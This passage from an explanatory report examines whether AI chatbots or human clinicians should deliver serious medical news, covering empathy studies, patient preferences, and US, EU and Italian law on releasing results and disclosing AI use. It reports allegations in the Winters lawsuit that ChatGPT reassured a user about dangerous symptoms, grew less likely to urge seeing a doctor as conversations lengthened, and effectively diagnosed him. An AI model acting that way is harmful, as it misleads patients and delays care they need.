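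The complaint also alleges that reminders to consult a doctor became rarer as the conversations grew longer. The test by Ramaswamy and colleagues would not have detected such a change, because it scored single answers to self-contained descriptions. When a cancer patient discusses every scan and side effect with the same chatbot for a year, the conversation is much more like Winters's than like the test. Researchers would need to follow such conversations for months to learn whether the advice gets worse.

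### At night, and before the appointment

For a patient who finds a lump in the evening, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often an internet search or a sleepless night. One of the Antalya patients was in this position and asked ChatGPT what the good and bad possibilities were and which kind of surgeon to see. When another patient could not reach her doctor about pain during chemotherapy, ChatGPT's explanation calmed her.

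Patients also liked being able to ask the same question again, an advantage over a phone call in which the patient stops listening after the word "cancer". Among KFF's health users, 18 percent said a major reason they turned to AI was that they had no regular clinician or couldn't get an appointment. In the San Diego trial, patients without a college degree were keener to use the chatbot again than those with one. Only about one participant in six lacked a degree, so this is at most a hopeful sign that the people who struggle most with portal reports may have the most to gain.

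Chatbots may also improve the appointment that follows. In Gallup's survey, 46 percent of users said that AI had made them more confident when talking to a clinician. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app, compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions designed to prepare people for a visit. Users of the special versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, but participants answered the study's survey right after the chat, before any visit had taken place.

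In an experiment that did look at visits, *Directional AI Advice* (2026) found no sign that access to a chatbot kept patients from seeing a doctor. Doctors thought the patients with access were better prepared and communicated more clearly, though the researchers call the doctors' survey only suggestive. But those patients reported less smooth communication and were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Perhaps they arrived with their own interpretation and were disappointed when the doctor disagreed.

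## Does it matter whether the messenger is human?

Some people would object to hearing about a tumour from a chatbot, even if it got the facts right, gave a warning first and chose kind words. Others think a chatbot might do it better than many doctors.

### What a machine has in its favour

A doctor with bad news to give may be tired, late for the next patient or dreading the conversation. Software has no next patient and can answer the same question five times at three in the morning. The Stanford physician Jonathan Chen tested this by asking a chatbot to counsel him while he played a relative of someone with advanced dementia who might need a feeding tube. He concluded that humans "do not have a monopoly on empathy", according to Handler (2024), in *Can AI Deliver Compassion?*

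A machine might also spare patients the strain of dealing with another person. Hoorn and Winter (2017), in *Here Comes the Bad News*, suggest that coping with a doctor's sorry face leaves patients less attention for the information, and that they need not feel embarrassed about crying in front of a robot. In *Robot-Assisted Approach to Diabetes Care Consultations*, a Japanese study, patients found sensitive topics easier to discuss with a robot than with staff, although staff chose the robot's questions and replies. But those patients were giving information, which is a different experience from receiving a serious result.

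Some doctors might be glad to hand over the job of breaking bad news. Doctors interviewed for *Physicians’ Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* felt that they became the "bad messenger" whatever words they chose.

### Warmer words

In writing, LLMs usually come across as kinder than clinicians. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review by Richter, Buszello and colleagues, pooled four studies and found that raters scored LLM replies 1.02 standard deviations higher for empathy than clinicians' replies, a large gap. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 studies and found a gap of 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. The second review covers all four of the studies pooled in the first, so it is not independent confirmation.

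The best-known study in both reviews, by Ayers and colleagues, took 195 questions from a public online forum. Clinicians rated 45.1 percent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of the physicians' answers. But the physicians were answering strangers without pay, and their answers averaged 52 words, which left little room for sympathy, while ChatGPT's averaged 211. In a study of 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis, the gap in empathy ratings was only 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50.

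Howcroft and colleagues note that in all 15 studies they reviewed, the replies were rated by observers with nothing at stake rather than by the patients who had asked the questions. Fourteen of the studies measured empathy with unvalidated methods, most often a single question. All the raters judged written text, so their scores did not reflect tone of voice, facial expression or silence.

One result favors the human doctors, and it comes from the material most like a real conversation. Yan and colleagues found no difference between ChatGPT and gastroenterologists on single questions about bowel disease. But when raters compared excerpts from consultations with several exchanges, they judged ChatGPT less empathetic, perhaps because it missed emotional cues from one exchange to the next. Picking up those cues is most of what a clinician following SPIKES has to do after giving the news. The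 study used GPT-3.5, and newer models may well do better, but a high score for a single written reply is weak evidence of this skill.

A warm tone can also make mistakes harder to notice. In one study that Richter and colleagues reviewed, 64 patients rated ChatGPT's answers highly but could not tell which ones physicians had marked as potentially harmful. Patients' ratings of a kind message are therefore poor evidence that its content is safe. This is not a reason to prefer answers from the human experts, who gave more harmful advice than ChatGPT did.

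### A robot doctor on video

Hoorn and Winter tested how people respond to bad news from a machine. They filmed a robot called Alice, which had a girl's face, a visibly mechanical body and a young woman's voice, telling the viewer that tests had shown Bekhterev's disease, a rheumatic illness. The robot explained that the disease was genetic, prescribed medication and offered another appointment in two weeks. The 134 Dutch viewers rated the robot doctor and its message. Hoorn and Winter compared these ratings with those from an earlier experiment, in which 115 people had watched a human doctor read the same script.

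On a seven-point scale, viewers rated the robot 4.11 as a doctor and the human 3.57. The gap was wider for the message itself, which they rated 4.99 from the robot and 3.55 from the human. Those who watched the robot were also slightly more willing to follow the treatment advice, but that difference disappeared under a second statistical method.

Neither group was ill. They were about 28 on average and imagined a diagnosis during a 90-second clip. Hoorn and Winter did not randomly assign people to the human or the robot, because the human data came from someone else's study. They used one robot and one human doctor, and viewers may have found that doctor unappealing. The scripts also varied in whether the doctor called the results good, not good, bad or not bad, so about half the viewers heard a fairly positive version of the news.

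Viewers' average scores were 2.6 to 3.0 out of 7 for friendly feelings towards the robot and 3.0 to 3.4 for wanting to consult it again. These are all below the midpoint, although Hoorn and Winter describe the robot as involving and say that people wanted to consult it again. Viewers seem to have respected the robot's delivery without warming to it. Hoorn and Winter think that a human should probably tell people about severe illnesses such as cancer, and that a robot might do for constipation or a skin condition.

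### A price offer and a diagnosis

Marketing researchers have stronger evidence that people sometimes take bad news better from a machine. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) found that customers were more satisfied with a worse-than-expected offer, and more likely to buy, when it came from an AI agent rather than a person. Its example is a ride home that unexpectedly costs three times as much as the ride out. When the offer was better than expected, customers responded better to a person.

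Garvey and colleagues attribute both results to the intentions people read into an offer. A person who triples the price looks greedy and one who cuts it looks generous, while a machine seems neither. When the AI looked more human, customers gave it more credit for a good offer.

A diagnosis is very different from a price. The doctor did not cause the tumour and usually gains nothing from it, so the patient has less reason to suspect greed. Patients also have no equivalent of refusing a fare and taking the bus. The experiments measured whether people would buy, but patients should not accept a diagnosis as customers accept a price, because questioning a result may catch a mistake. Garvey and colleagues worry about using AI to overcome customers' resistance to poor offers, and the same worry applies to patients who ought to seek a second opinion.

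Some medical news does resemble an offer, such as an insurer's refusal to pay or a surgeon's decision not to operate. In Ningbo, Zhu thought that some patients mistook a call about a suspicious scan for an attempt to get their money. Such patients might be less likely to suspect a machine of greed than a doctor, although they could still suspect the hospital that runs it.

### The same words under another label

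In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran two experiments in which 2,280 people read identical answers to medical questions. Some were told that a physician had written the answers, some that an AI had, and some that a physician had worked with an AI. People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment. In the second, they were also less willing to follow it. They found it equally easy to understand whoever they thought had written it.

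Labeling a message as coming from both AI and a physician lowered its ratings about as much as labeling it as coming from AI alone. People may also think less of a doctor who uses AI for unrelated work. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the description mentioned AI, even for administrative work. These findings seem to conflict with surveys such as the one in Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?*, in which patients were far more comfortable with AI when humans oversaw it. Perhaps human oversight reassures people about the use of AI but does not make a particular message feel more personal.

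Participants in Reis's experiments had to imagine that somebody else had asked the questions, which concerned giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. In the nine studies reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 participants instead described emotional situations of their own and received an AI-written reply. Those who believed that a person had written it found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The benefit shrank if they suspected that the person had used AI.

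*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that replies showing an understanding of the person's feelings scored almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI. Scores fell more for replies that claimed to share the feeling, or to care, when people thought they came from a machine. Many participants chose to wait for a human reply when they could have had an AI reply at once. Some chose to wait just for a person to read what they had written, without replying.

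Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found much weaker effects. Participants read advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by people, with true or false authorship labels. In the first experiment, the labels made no significant difference. In the second, which displayed the label on every page, an AI label lowered ratings for overall quality and shared emotion. GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice on most measures, whatever the label.

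A hospital that intends to be truthful needs to know how AI text labelled as AI compares with human text labelled as human. In Festor's first experiment, the AI text scored higher for quality, at 3.91 out of 5 against 3.64 for the human text. It scored lower for sharing the reader's emotions, at 3.23 against 3.46, though that gap could be chance. An honest label need not cancel the advantage of better writing. But Festor and colleagues had picked the GPT-4 texts that earlier readers found most human, and none of their participants needed comfort. They suggest that people in medical or palliative care might be more reluctant to accept sympathy from a machine. Rubin's participants, who described troubles of their own, are probably a better guide to how patients would react.

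Guo and Chen (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, used the most serious diagnoses of any of these experiments. They gave 249 people scenarios about AIDS or heart disease, with a diagnosis from an AI, a human, or an AI with human involvement. People trusted the human's diagnosis most, but the source made no detectable difference to how they felt emotionally, though a sample this small could have missed a modest effect. Guo and Chen had also expected people to prefer a machine for AIDS, where a doctor might judge them, but found no sign of this. Explaining how the diagnosis was reached improved ratings for all three sources.

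Trust could matter more than comfort when the news is hard to believe. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a 2026 experiment, found that people trusted advice more if it supposedly came from a nurse, but that whether the advice matched their expectations had a larger effect. A cancer diagnosis rarely matches the expectations of someone who feels well. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, patients asked about surgery preferred a human doctor with less accurate information to an AI alone with better information.

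### No trial with a real diagnosis

No published study appears to have compared how patients react to hearing from AI and from a person that they have a newly diagnosed serious disease. Staff tell patients the results of the diabetic eye test, and the eSMARTER trial concerns the risk of Alzheimer's disease, not a diagnosis.

The closest study with cancer patients involved people who already knew their diagnosis. In a pilot, ChristianaCare (2026), an American health system, gave patients an AI-generated physician avatar to use before their first visit to a radiation oncologist. Those who used it reported less stress and a better understanding of their treatment.

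A trial of having AI tell patients their diagnoses would be hard to run. Many patients in the Danish telephone trial refused to be randomly assigned a way of hearing their news, even though everyone would hear it from a person. Researchers could start with patients who ask to hear from a machine. That would show whether people who want this arrangement can bear it, but not whether other patients could.

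### Machines, or absence?

In March 2019 Ernest Quintana, 78, was in intensive care at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California, with his granddaughter beside him. A doctor on the video screen of a wheeled machine told him that his lungs were failing and that he might not live to go home for hospice care. He was hard of hearing and the machine could not reach the side of his better ear, so his granddaughter had to repeat the news to him. He died two days later.

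A doctor spoke every word of the news live, but Quintana's family told reporters that such news should come from a human being, not a machine. The hospital objected to the term "robot", said doctors had already visited Quintana in person, and acknowledged that it had fallen short of the family's expectations.

The family seems to have objected to the doctor's physical absence. The doctor could not sit down, move to the other side of the bed or touch the patient. Yet absence alone does not upset everyone. The three quarters of Dallas cancer patients who wanted to hear from a clinician included those who would accept a phone or video call, according to HealthDay's *Most patients want docs to break cancer news directly* (2026), and the Danish telephone trial found no clear increase in distress. But those patients already knew the clinic. A dying man in a hospital full of doctors could reasonably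 expect one to come to his bed.

A doctor who is in the room can also give the patient little support. *Cancer patients' experiences and preferences when receiving bad news* describes a patient whose doctor never asked whether they were alone or had someone to call for a lift. The patient does not remember getting home. Another got the diagnosis in "a very, very short phone call". A third sat with a doctor, heard the news clearly, and remembered seeing in his eyes that it was serious.

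The danger of giving bad news remotely is that nobody notices how the patient takes it. *In‐patient suicide after telephone delivery of bad news* describes a hospital patient with suspected COVID-19 who died by suicide after hearing bad news by phone. One case cannot establish that the call caused the death or that a visit would have prevented it. It is still a reason to make sure that someone is with the patient afterwards, whether a human or an AI breaks the news.

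Researchers could separate the two objections by comparing a doctor in the room, a doctor on a screen and software on the same screen. Hoorn and Winter compared only the last two, with both the doctor and the robot on video. They accept that a doctor in the room might have done better than the robot.

### Someone who answers for the news

One argument for a human messenger that does not depend on ratings is that somebody should answer for the news. "There has to be a physician behind it," a Belgian prostate cancer patient told Koshmanova and colleagues, whose participants also found errors by AI less acceptable than errors by doctors. A doctor could answer for a result without announcing it, as when a letter carries a consultant's name. But a doctor who gives the news herself can also respond when the patient asks, "Are you sure?" She can explain her doubts, offer to have the biopsy sample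 checked again, and be held to what she says.

A related argument is that whoever delivers the news should be able to act on it. A chatbot that can book appointments partly meets this requirement, but it cannot decide to change the treatment or persuade a surgeon to see the patient sooner. This argument supports having a clinician readily available, but it less clearly supports having a clinician break the news.

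The argument from presence is that a frightened person should not be alone. Of the 28 patients in Koshmanova's study who were hesitant about AI or against it, 52 percent were highly concerned about losing human connection, a larger share than for any other concern. One feared for people who "don't have someone behind them to hold their hand". Hoorn and Winter suggest that patients might prefer to share their emotions with people they love instead of the person who brings the news. Loved ones can provide that support when they are nearby, but many patients read their results alone.

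### Sympathy from something that may feel nothing

When an LLM writes "I'm so sorry", a reader may believe that it feels sorry. Festor and colleagues summarise a philosophical argument that AI cannot in principle have emotional empathy, because it cannot experience what the patient is feeling. On this view, simulated sympathy deceives people when they are especially easy to deceive.

Doctors also say they are sorry when they are too tired to feel it, and SPIKES gives them suggested wording. Unlike software, though, a doctor who says the words badly is still a person who could care and has a duty to. Labelling messages written by software avoids deceiving patients, but labels are easy to forget. In Festor's first experiment, 288 of 931 participants could not correctly recall what the researchers had told them about the author. Festor and colleagues also warn that people may respond to the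 wording more than to what they know about its source, and so trust a system more than they should.

A better remedy is to change the wording so that the software doesn't claim to share the patient's fear. It can tell her that most people find such a result frightening, and ask what worries her most. Rubin's results suggest that this change would lose little, since people valued expressions of understanding almost as much when they were labeled as coming from AI. *Communicating Bad News*, a study of how clinicians' practice could guide the design of health technology, offers similar ideas only as hypotheses to test, and expresses doubt that technology can reproduce everything people do.

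### Compared with which doctor?

Defenders of machines can fairly say that critics compare machines with an ideal doctor. In the Berlin survey by Igde and colleagues, 95.4 percent of the women thought doctors should get better at delivering bad news. A patient whose real alternative is a rushed stranger might be better off with an unhurried, well-written explanation from software.

This argument is stronger for some failings than for others. A machine could avoid haste and jargon, but it would not help the patient who had nobody to take her home, and it could make that problem more common by letting hospitals deliver news to people wherever they are. The comparison should also count the errors real machines make, just as it counts the failings of real doctors.

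Another argument for letting a machine deliver the news is that the patient may hear it sooner. A patient may prefer to wait for a person, as many of Rubin's participants did, but they were waiting for sympathy, not to learn whether they had cancer. Even so, delay justifies using a machine only where no clinician can call soon. If the doctor already has the result and could call that afternoon, the clinic can end the wait without a machine.

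## Who is answerable, and what does the law require?

Few laws deal directly with breaking bad news. A clinic has to work out its duties from rules on medical records, AI, professional licensing, medical devices and compensation, most of which lawmakers wrote for other purposes. Some of these rules conflict, and several don't cover general-purpose chatbots.

### How soon the patient must get the result

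American hospitals that post results immediately usually do so because of the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The act prohibits information blocking, meaning practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information, unless another law requires the practice or a regulation excuses it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) writes the regulations. According to ONC's *FAQ Topics* (2021), a hospital has no duty to post results before a patient asks for them, but it must respond promptly once a patient does. A patient who has asked may see a result at the same time as the doctor who ordered the test.

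The preventing harm exception, one of the regulations, lets a clinician withhold a result to reduce a risk to someone's life or physical safety. The clinician must judge the risk for the particular patient, but can do so when ordering the test, based on the results that might come back. ONC does not accept delaying all results by several days so that doctors can check each one. According to Curi, a company that insures doctors, emotional harm alone does not justify withholding a result. So a doctor may hold back a report if they have reason to fear that the patient will attempt suicide on reading it, but not if they expect only distress.

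Patients can ask a hospital to delay releasing a result. Under ONC's *FAQ Topics* (2022), the hospital is probably not blocking information if it agrees with the patient on when to release the result, such as after three days or once the clinician has reviewed it, and keeps to that agreement. The choice that genetic counsellors in Pennsylvania offered before the test therefore fits the federal rule.

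The law is less clear about a doctor who holds one result for a few hours to phone the patient first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Does the Information Blocking Rule Permit Delaying the Release* (2021), a law firm's analysis, argues that ONC's guidance discourages this without fully settling whether it is illegal. A healthcare provider breaks the rule only by doing something it knows is unreasonable, so waiting until that afternoon's appointment seems fairly easy to defend. But few hospitals want to be the test case, since Medicare can cut payments to those that block information.

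The information-blocking regulations did not change in 2026. ONC had proposed amending them, but Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the government put those proposals off when it issued the final rule in October. The rule itself, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), amends the regulations on certifying record software but not those on information blocking.

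The government changed HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, in November. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that healthcare organisations will have 15 days to answer a request for records, half the previous limit, and must transfer records to patients' health apps free of charge. The new limit does not allow a hospital to withhold a biopsy report for two weeks, because the information-blocking rule still applies. The free transfers should make it easier for patients to give their records to a chatbot.

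Some states require the delay that the federal rule discourages. A Texas law in force since September 2023 bars the electronic release of certain sensitive results until the third day after they are final. It covers genetic markers and any pathology or radiology report with a reasonable likelihood of showing cancer. Kentucky has had a similar 72-hour rule since 2022, but lets the clinician release the result sooner. California bars clinics from posting certain results that reveal cancer until a health professional has discussed them with the patient, but sets no number of days. Hospitals in these states do not break the federal rule by waiting, since it exempts practices that another law requires.

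Texas's three-day delay is often too short. Of the Dallas patients who learned of their cancer from the portal, only 45 percent had talked to their clinical team within three days. If clinics kept to that pace, the delay would end before most of the conversations took place. The Texas law covered only the last four months of the diagnoses in that survey, so patients in Dallas may now be less likely to read the news first. California's rule ensures that the conversation comes before the result appears on the portal, but if the clinic forgets to call, the patient can't find the result there.

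The European Union leaves the choice to its member states. Its regulation on the European Health Data Space, which came into force in March 2025, gives people a right to see their electronic health data as soon as a provider registers it. Article 3 lets a country delay access for a limited time, until a health professional can explain information that could significantly affect the patient's health. Unlike the American exception, this wording covers news that would cause only emotional harm. The right will not apply to test results and medical images until March 2031, so national rules govern access to them until then.

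Australia's national record system, My Health Record, used to hide most pathology and imaging reports from patients for seven days so that a doctor could speak to them first. In 2025 the government removed the wait for most pathology results but kept a delay for some kinds of report, including those on tissue samples and genetic tests. Because the delay depends on the kind of test, patients can't tell from it whether their result is serious.

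None of these rules clearly covers an AI flag that a radiologist has dismissed. If an American hospital stores the flag in the records it uses to make decisions about the patient, the flag is probably part of the health information she can request. If the flag stays in the radiology department's queue and the hospital deletes it, she may have nothing to request. Hospitals' storage settings may therefore determine whether patients can get dismissed flags, without the hospitals having decided whether patients ought to see them.

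### When the patient must know that AI took part

Texas has the broadest AI notice law of any American state discussed here. The law firm Akerman describes two statutes. The first, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they personally review its output before making a clinical decision, and requires them to tell patients they are using it. The second, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires a conspicuous written notice when a practitioner uses AI in diagnosis or treatment. The patient must get the notice before or during the interaction, or as soon as practicable in an emergency. The state attorney general can seek penalties of $10,000 to $200,000 per violation.

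California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's clinical information that a clinic produces with generative AI. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed it. The Medical Board of California (2026) notes that the state's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to tell patients that they use AI, though other laws, such as privacy laws, may apply.

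The two states therefore protect different patients. Software helped find Diane McCallum's tumour, and her doctors explained the diagnosis. A patient in her position would be entitled to a notice in Texas but not under AB 3030. If a pathologist worked without AI and the patient then got an unreviewed explanation from an LLM, the patient would be entitled to a notice in California. In Texas, the patient's entitlement would depend on whether explaining a diagnosis is part of "diagnosis or treatment".

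California's exemption gives clinics a reason to check drafts, since a checked draft needs no notice. But it treats a message that a doctor rewrote the same as one she skimmed and approved. If the Indian cataract surgeons had worked in California, their patients would have had no right to know who wrote the drafts that the surgeons read and left unchanged. The exemption makes most sense if review is thorough, and the studies of drafted messages give some reason to doubt that it is.

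Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, suppliers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This covers a hospital's chatbot but probably not a reviewed draft, since the patient is corresponding with the clinic and not with the software. Article 50's rule on labelling AI-written text applies only to text published to inform the public.

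Italy goes further with Article 7 of Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025, which gives patients a right to be informed that AI is being used in their care, with no exception for output that a doctor has checked. It does not specify when or how, so a poster in the waiting room could arguably satisfy it.

| Law | AI helped to find the disease | Reviewed draft | Clinic's own chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
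| Texas | Notice required | Unclear | Required if it is part of diagnosis or treatment |
| California, AB 3030 | Not required | Exempt | Required for clinical information |
| EU, Article 50 | Not required | Probably not required | Required unless obvious |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Right to be informed | Probably a right to be informed | Right to be informed |

The American laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that by July the department had acted against only one, a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and the state had since narrowed it.

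### Whether AI may tell the patient alone

Medical device regulators approve software for a stated purpose, and that purpose limits which findings the software may report. The FDA authorised the autonomous eye test for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with diabetic eye disease. The authorisation does not specify who gives the patient the result, because the FDA regulates products while the states regulate medical practice.

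The FDA let Apple sell its irregular rhythm notification without a prescription. The alert goes straight to the wearer and prompts them to seek medical advice, but it does not give a diagnosis. It makes a weaker claim than the test done with clinic staff present. It is sensible to handle serious findings the same way, with staff present when the conclusion is stronger. The FDA has also begun to clear LLMs that talk to patients. Manatt Health reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced the first such clearance, for a program that adjusts medication doses within limits set by the patient's clinician.

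A general-purpose chatbot needs no authorisation as a medical device as long as its maker does not offer it for diagnosis, since device law depends on a product's intended use. One of the women interviewed in Antalya learned from a chatbot that she had breast cancer. A company selling software specifically to give patients such news would first have to satisfy a device regulator, though the patient's experience may be the same.

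State legislators have also begun to set limits. California's AB 1979 became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect in January. According to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), clinics may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a professional licence. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can exercise their own judgement when software informs a patient's care. The law exempts automated communication that involves no professional judgement, such as messages telling patients that their records have been updated.

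A message that a new result is available is clearly allowed. It is less clear whether a portal chatbot performs a clinical function when it tells a patient that "invasive carcinoma" means cancer, and the summary does not specify this. The chatbot is only translating what the pathologist wrote, but deciding what to emphasise and how worried the patient should be looks more like professional judgement.

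The law might also apply to the autonomous eye test, because diagnosing disease from a retinal photograph ordinarily requires a licence and the software does it without a clinician. A clinic could reply that a doctor ordered the test and still decides on treatment, and the manufacturer might argue that federal device law overrides state law. Texas law is less of a problem because it requires practitioners to review the AI's output before a clinical decision, but not to read the photographs again.

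According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the state's nurses' association sponsored the California law. Opponents included the California Hospital Association and Epic, which makes one of the portal chatbots. Critics objected that the bill failed to distinguish AI that informs decisions from AI that replaces them. An earlier version would have barred clinical decisions based solely on software, but legislators had removed that provision by July.

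Most other new state laws concern therapy, not test results. Manatt Health counts 46 bills on AI in clinical care introduced in 27 states in 2026, and seven of the bills had become law by July. Maine, for example, bars AI from communicating therapeutically with mental health patients. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes a broader Delaware law that prevents any nonhuman entity from holding a doctor's or nurse's licence or using the title. ChristianaCare, whose physician avatar prepared patients for radiation oncology visits, is based in Delaware, so it would have to be careful what it calls the avatar. A California law in force since January 2026 also bans AI from implying that it holds a health licence.

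Italy's Law 132 treats AI as support for diagnosis and leaves the decision to the doctor. The EU AI Act's requirements for AI in medical devices, including human oversight, will not apply until August 2028, according to Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*.

The opposite approach would license the AI service itself. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a mostly conservative group that circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act*, which a member submitted and ALEC has not adopted as policy. It would create a new kind of healthcare provider, a company licensed to run AI that can diagnose, treat or prescribe without a human overseeing each case. New licensees would normally spend two years on a provisional licence. They would need a medical director, malpractice insurance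 and evidence that the AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same field. Before an autonomous service began, the patient would have to acknowledge that no human routinely oversees it.

The draft does not fit cancer well. It exempts AI that only advises, even if it advises patients directly, from licensing when the condition is chronic or non-critical, but not when it is "critical" or "time-sensitive". A critical condition involves physical instability, which people with an early tumour seldom have. A time-sensitive condition is one in which delay is likely to cause rapid deterioration, lasting harm or death. That could describe pancreatic cancer but perhaps not a slow-growing prostate tumour, so a company might need a licence for software that tells patients about the first but not the second.

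Lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa introduced bills based on a similar model from the Cicero Institute, a think tank. Both legislatures have adjourned, and Manatt Health did not expect either bill to advance this year. Utah is already testing AI that renews prescriptions. In April, the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, but officials refused, pointing out that a doctor still reviews every renewal in the first phase.

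### Who pays when the telling goes wrong

A patient may never learn she has cancer, may hear something false, or may hear the truth in a way that harms her. Compensation law handles the first two best, at least when the patient can show that late treatment made her illness worse. In many American courts, it is harder to recover damages for distress alone, so a patient who learned of her cancer from a screen on a Friday night, but was otherwise treated well, would probably have no claim worth bringing.

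Responsibility for AI errors can fall on several parties at once. Santangelo and colleagues describe three common situations in their review of the legal and medical literature. If a clinician accepts an obviously implausible output without proper review, the fault is mainly professional. If the software fails despite correct use, responsibility shifts towards the maker. If a hospital installs it without local testing, training, staff or monitoring, the institution may be mainly to blame.

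The ordering clinician faces the greatest legal risk. A doctor who orders a test generally has to follow up on the result, and posting it to a portal is a weak defence if the patient never opened it. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, another law firm's analysis, warns that clinicians who "rubber stamp" AI assessments risk negligence claims. That risk extends to AI drafts that a clinician has reviewed, since the clinician who sends one adopts its contents. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag is also at risk, because the software's record shows which area it flagged. Her written reason for dismissing the flag may be her best evidence that she looked properly.

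The worst case for a hospital is probably an AI flag that nobody follows up. An American or European hospital as short of staff as Zhu's in Ningbo would have a list of patients it had reason to think were ill but had not called, and a patient's lawyer would request that list as evidence.

A device maker has a reasonable defence to a single false alarm, because even a program that is as accurate as its documentation states will produce some. The revised Product Liability Directive will soon give European patients stronger rights against makers. It applies to products first sold in the EU after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and allows claims for medically recognised harm to psychological health. A patient who developed a diagnosable anxiety disorder because of defective software could in principle claim, but two weeks of ordinary fear would not be enough. Causation and professional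 fault remain matters for national law.

The law is least settled for chatbot companies, and Scott Winters's lawsuit over ChatGPT's reassurances about his symptoms may be the first to test it. His lawyers, from Tech Justice Law and two other organisations, make eight claims, including four that are standard in product cases. In those four, they argue that GPT-4o was defectively designed and carried inadequate warnings, pleading each point both as strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and as negligence. To win on strict liability, they must persuade the court to treat a chatbot as a product rather than a service.

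A fifth claim bears most directly on who may tell a patient about a disease. Winters's lawyers say that ChatGPT practised medicine by diagnosing him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nervous system, and drawing up a recovery plan. California makes it illegal to practise medicine without a licence. Under the state's evidence code, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence if the breach caused the kind of injury the law exists to prevent, to someone it exists to protect. OpenAI would then have to prove that it took due care.

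They also claim that ChatGPT broke California's law against AI implying that it holds a licence, but that law took effect on 1 January 2026, after Winters's embolism in July 2025. The remaining claims concern unfair business practices, a right to mental autonomy under the state constitution, and the personal responsibility of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly rushing safety tests.

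OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT is not a doctor would matter most to the licensing claim, but a disclaimer is a weaker defence if the product still diagnosed the user. Pennsylvania is testing the same legal theory without an injured patient. In May it sued Character Technologies under the state's medical practice law, alleging that the company's chatbot posed as a licensed psychiatrist. If courts accept that an AI company can practise medicine, companies whose chatbots interpret pathology reports will have to consider whether they are practising medicine too.

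Winters also wants the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, and to halt its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. Such an order would protect people who trust a chatbot too much. Depending on its wording, it might also stop ChatGPT from telling a patient what "adenocarcinoma" means in her own report. The court has grouped the case with other suits against OpenAI as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", according to ArentFox Schiff.

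If a chatbot misled a patient about a scan, she would have clearer written evidence than Winters, because the radiologist's report would show what the chatbot should have told her. But the clinic should have called her, so the chatbot company could blame it for the delay. The clinic could answer that it had posted an accurate report, as federal law encourages, and could not know what she did with it.

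Legislators have noticed that AI companies and clinicians can blame each other. Manatt Health counts about 20 state bills on AI liability introduced in 2026, none of which had passed by July. One would stop developers from arguing that they aren't responsible because a clinician failed to override the AI, and another would extend malpractice to excessive reliance on AI. If both were in force, a patient harmed by an error in an AI draft that a doctor had reviewed could bring claims against both the company and the doctor. Without them, it is easier to bring a claim against the doctor who approved the draft than against the company.

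ALEC's draft would make the licensed AI company owe patients a professional duty and carry insurance, for example $1 million per incident. But it would cap non-economic damages, which compensate for pain and distress, against companies on provisional licences unless they had been grossly negligent, reckless or wilful. Someone who suffered because software broke the news badly would mostly be claiming these damages.

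## How should findings be routed, and what checks are needed?

The law leaves hospitals and clinics to make most decisions about who tells the patient. They can make many of these decisions on the day a doctor orders the test, before there is any news to give.

### The conversation at the time of ordering

Ross and colleagues propose a five-step conversation, modelled on the way paediatricians tell parents what to expect in the coming months. The clinician tells the patient that they may see the result before the clinic can contact them, that they can look at once or wait, and that if they look, they can read about the result on MedlinePlus, an American government health website. The clinician then describes the best and worst cases and how the clinic would get in touch in each, and invites questions. A cholesterol test may need only a sentence about the portal, while complex imaging, genetic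 tests and pathology call for all five steps.

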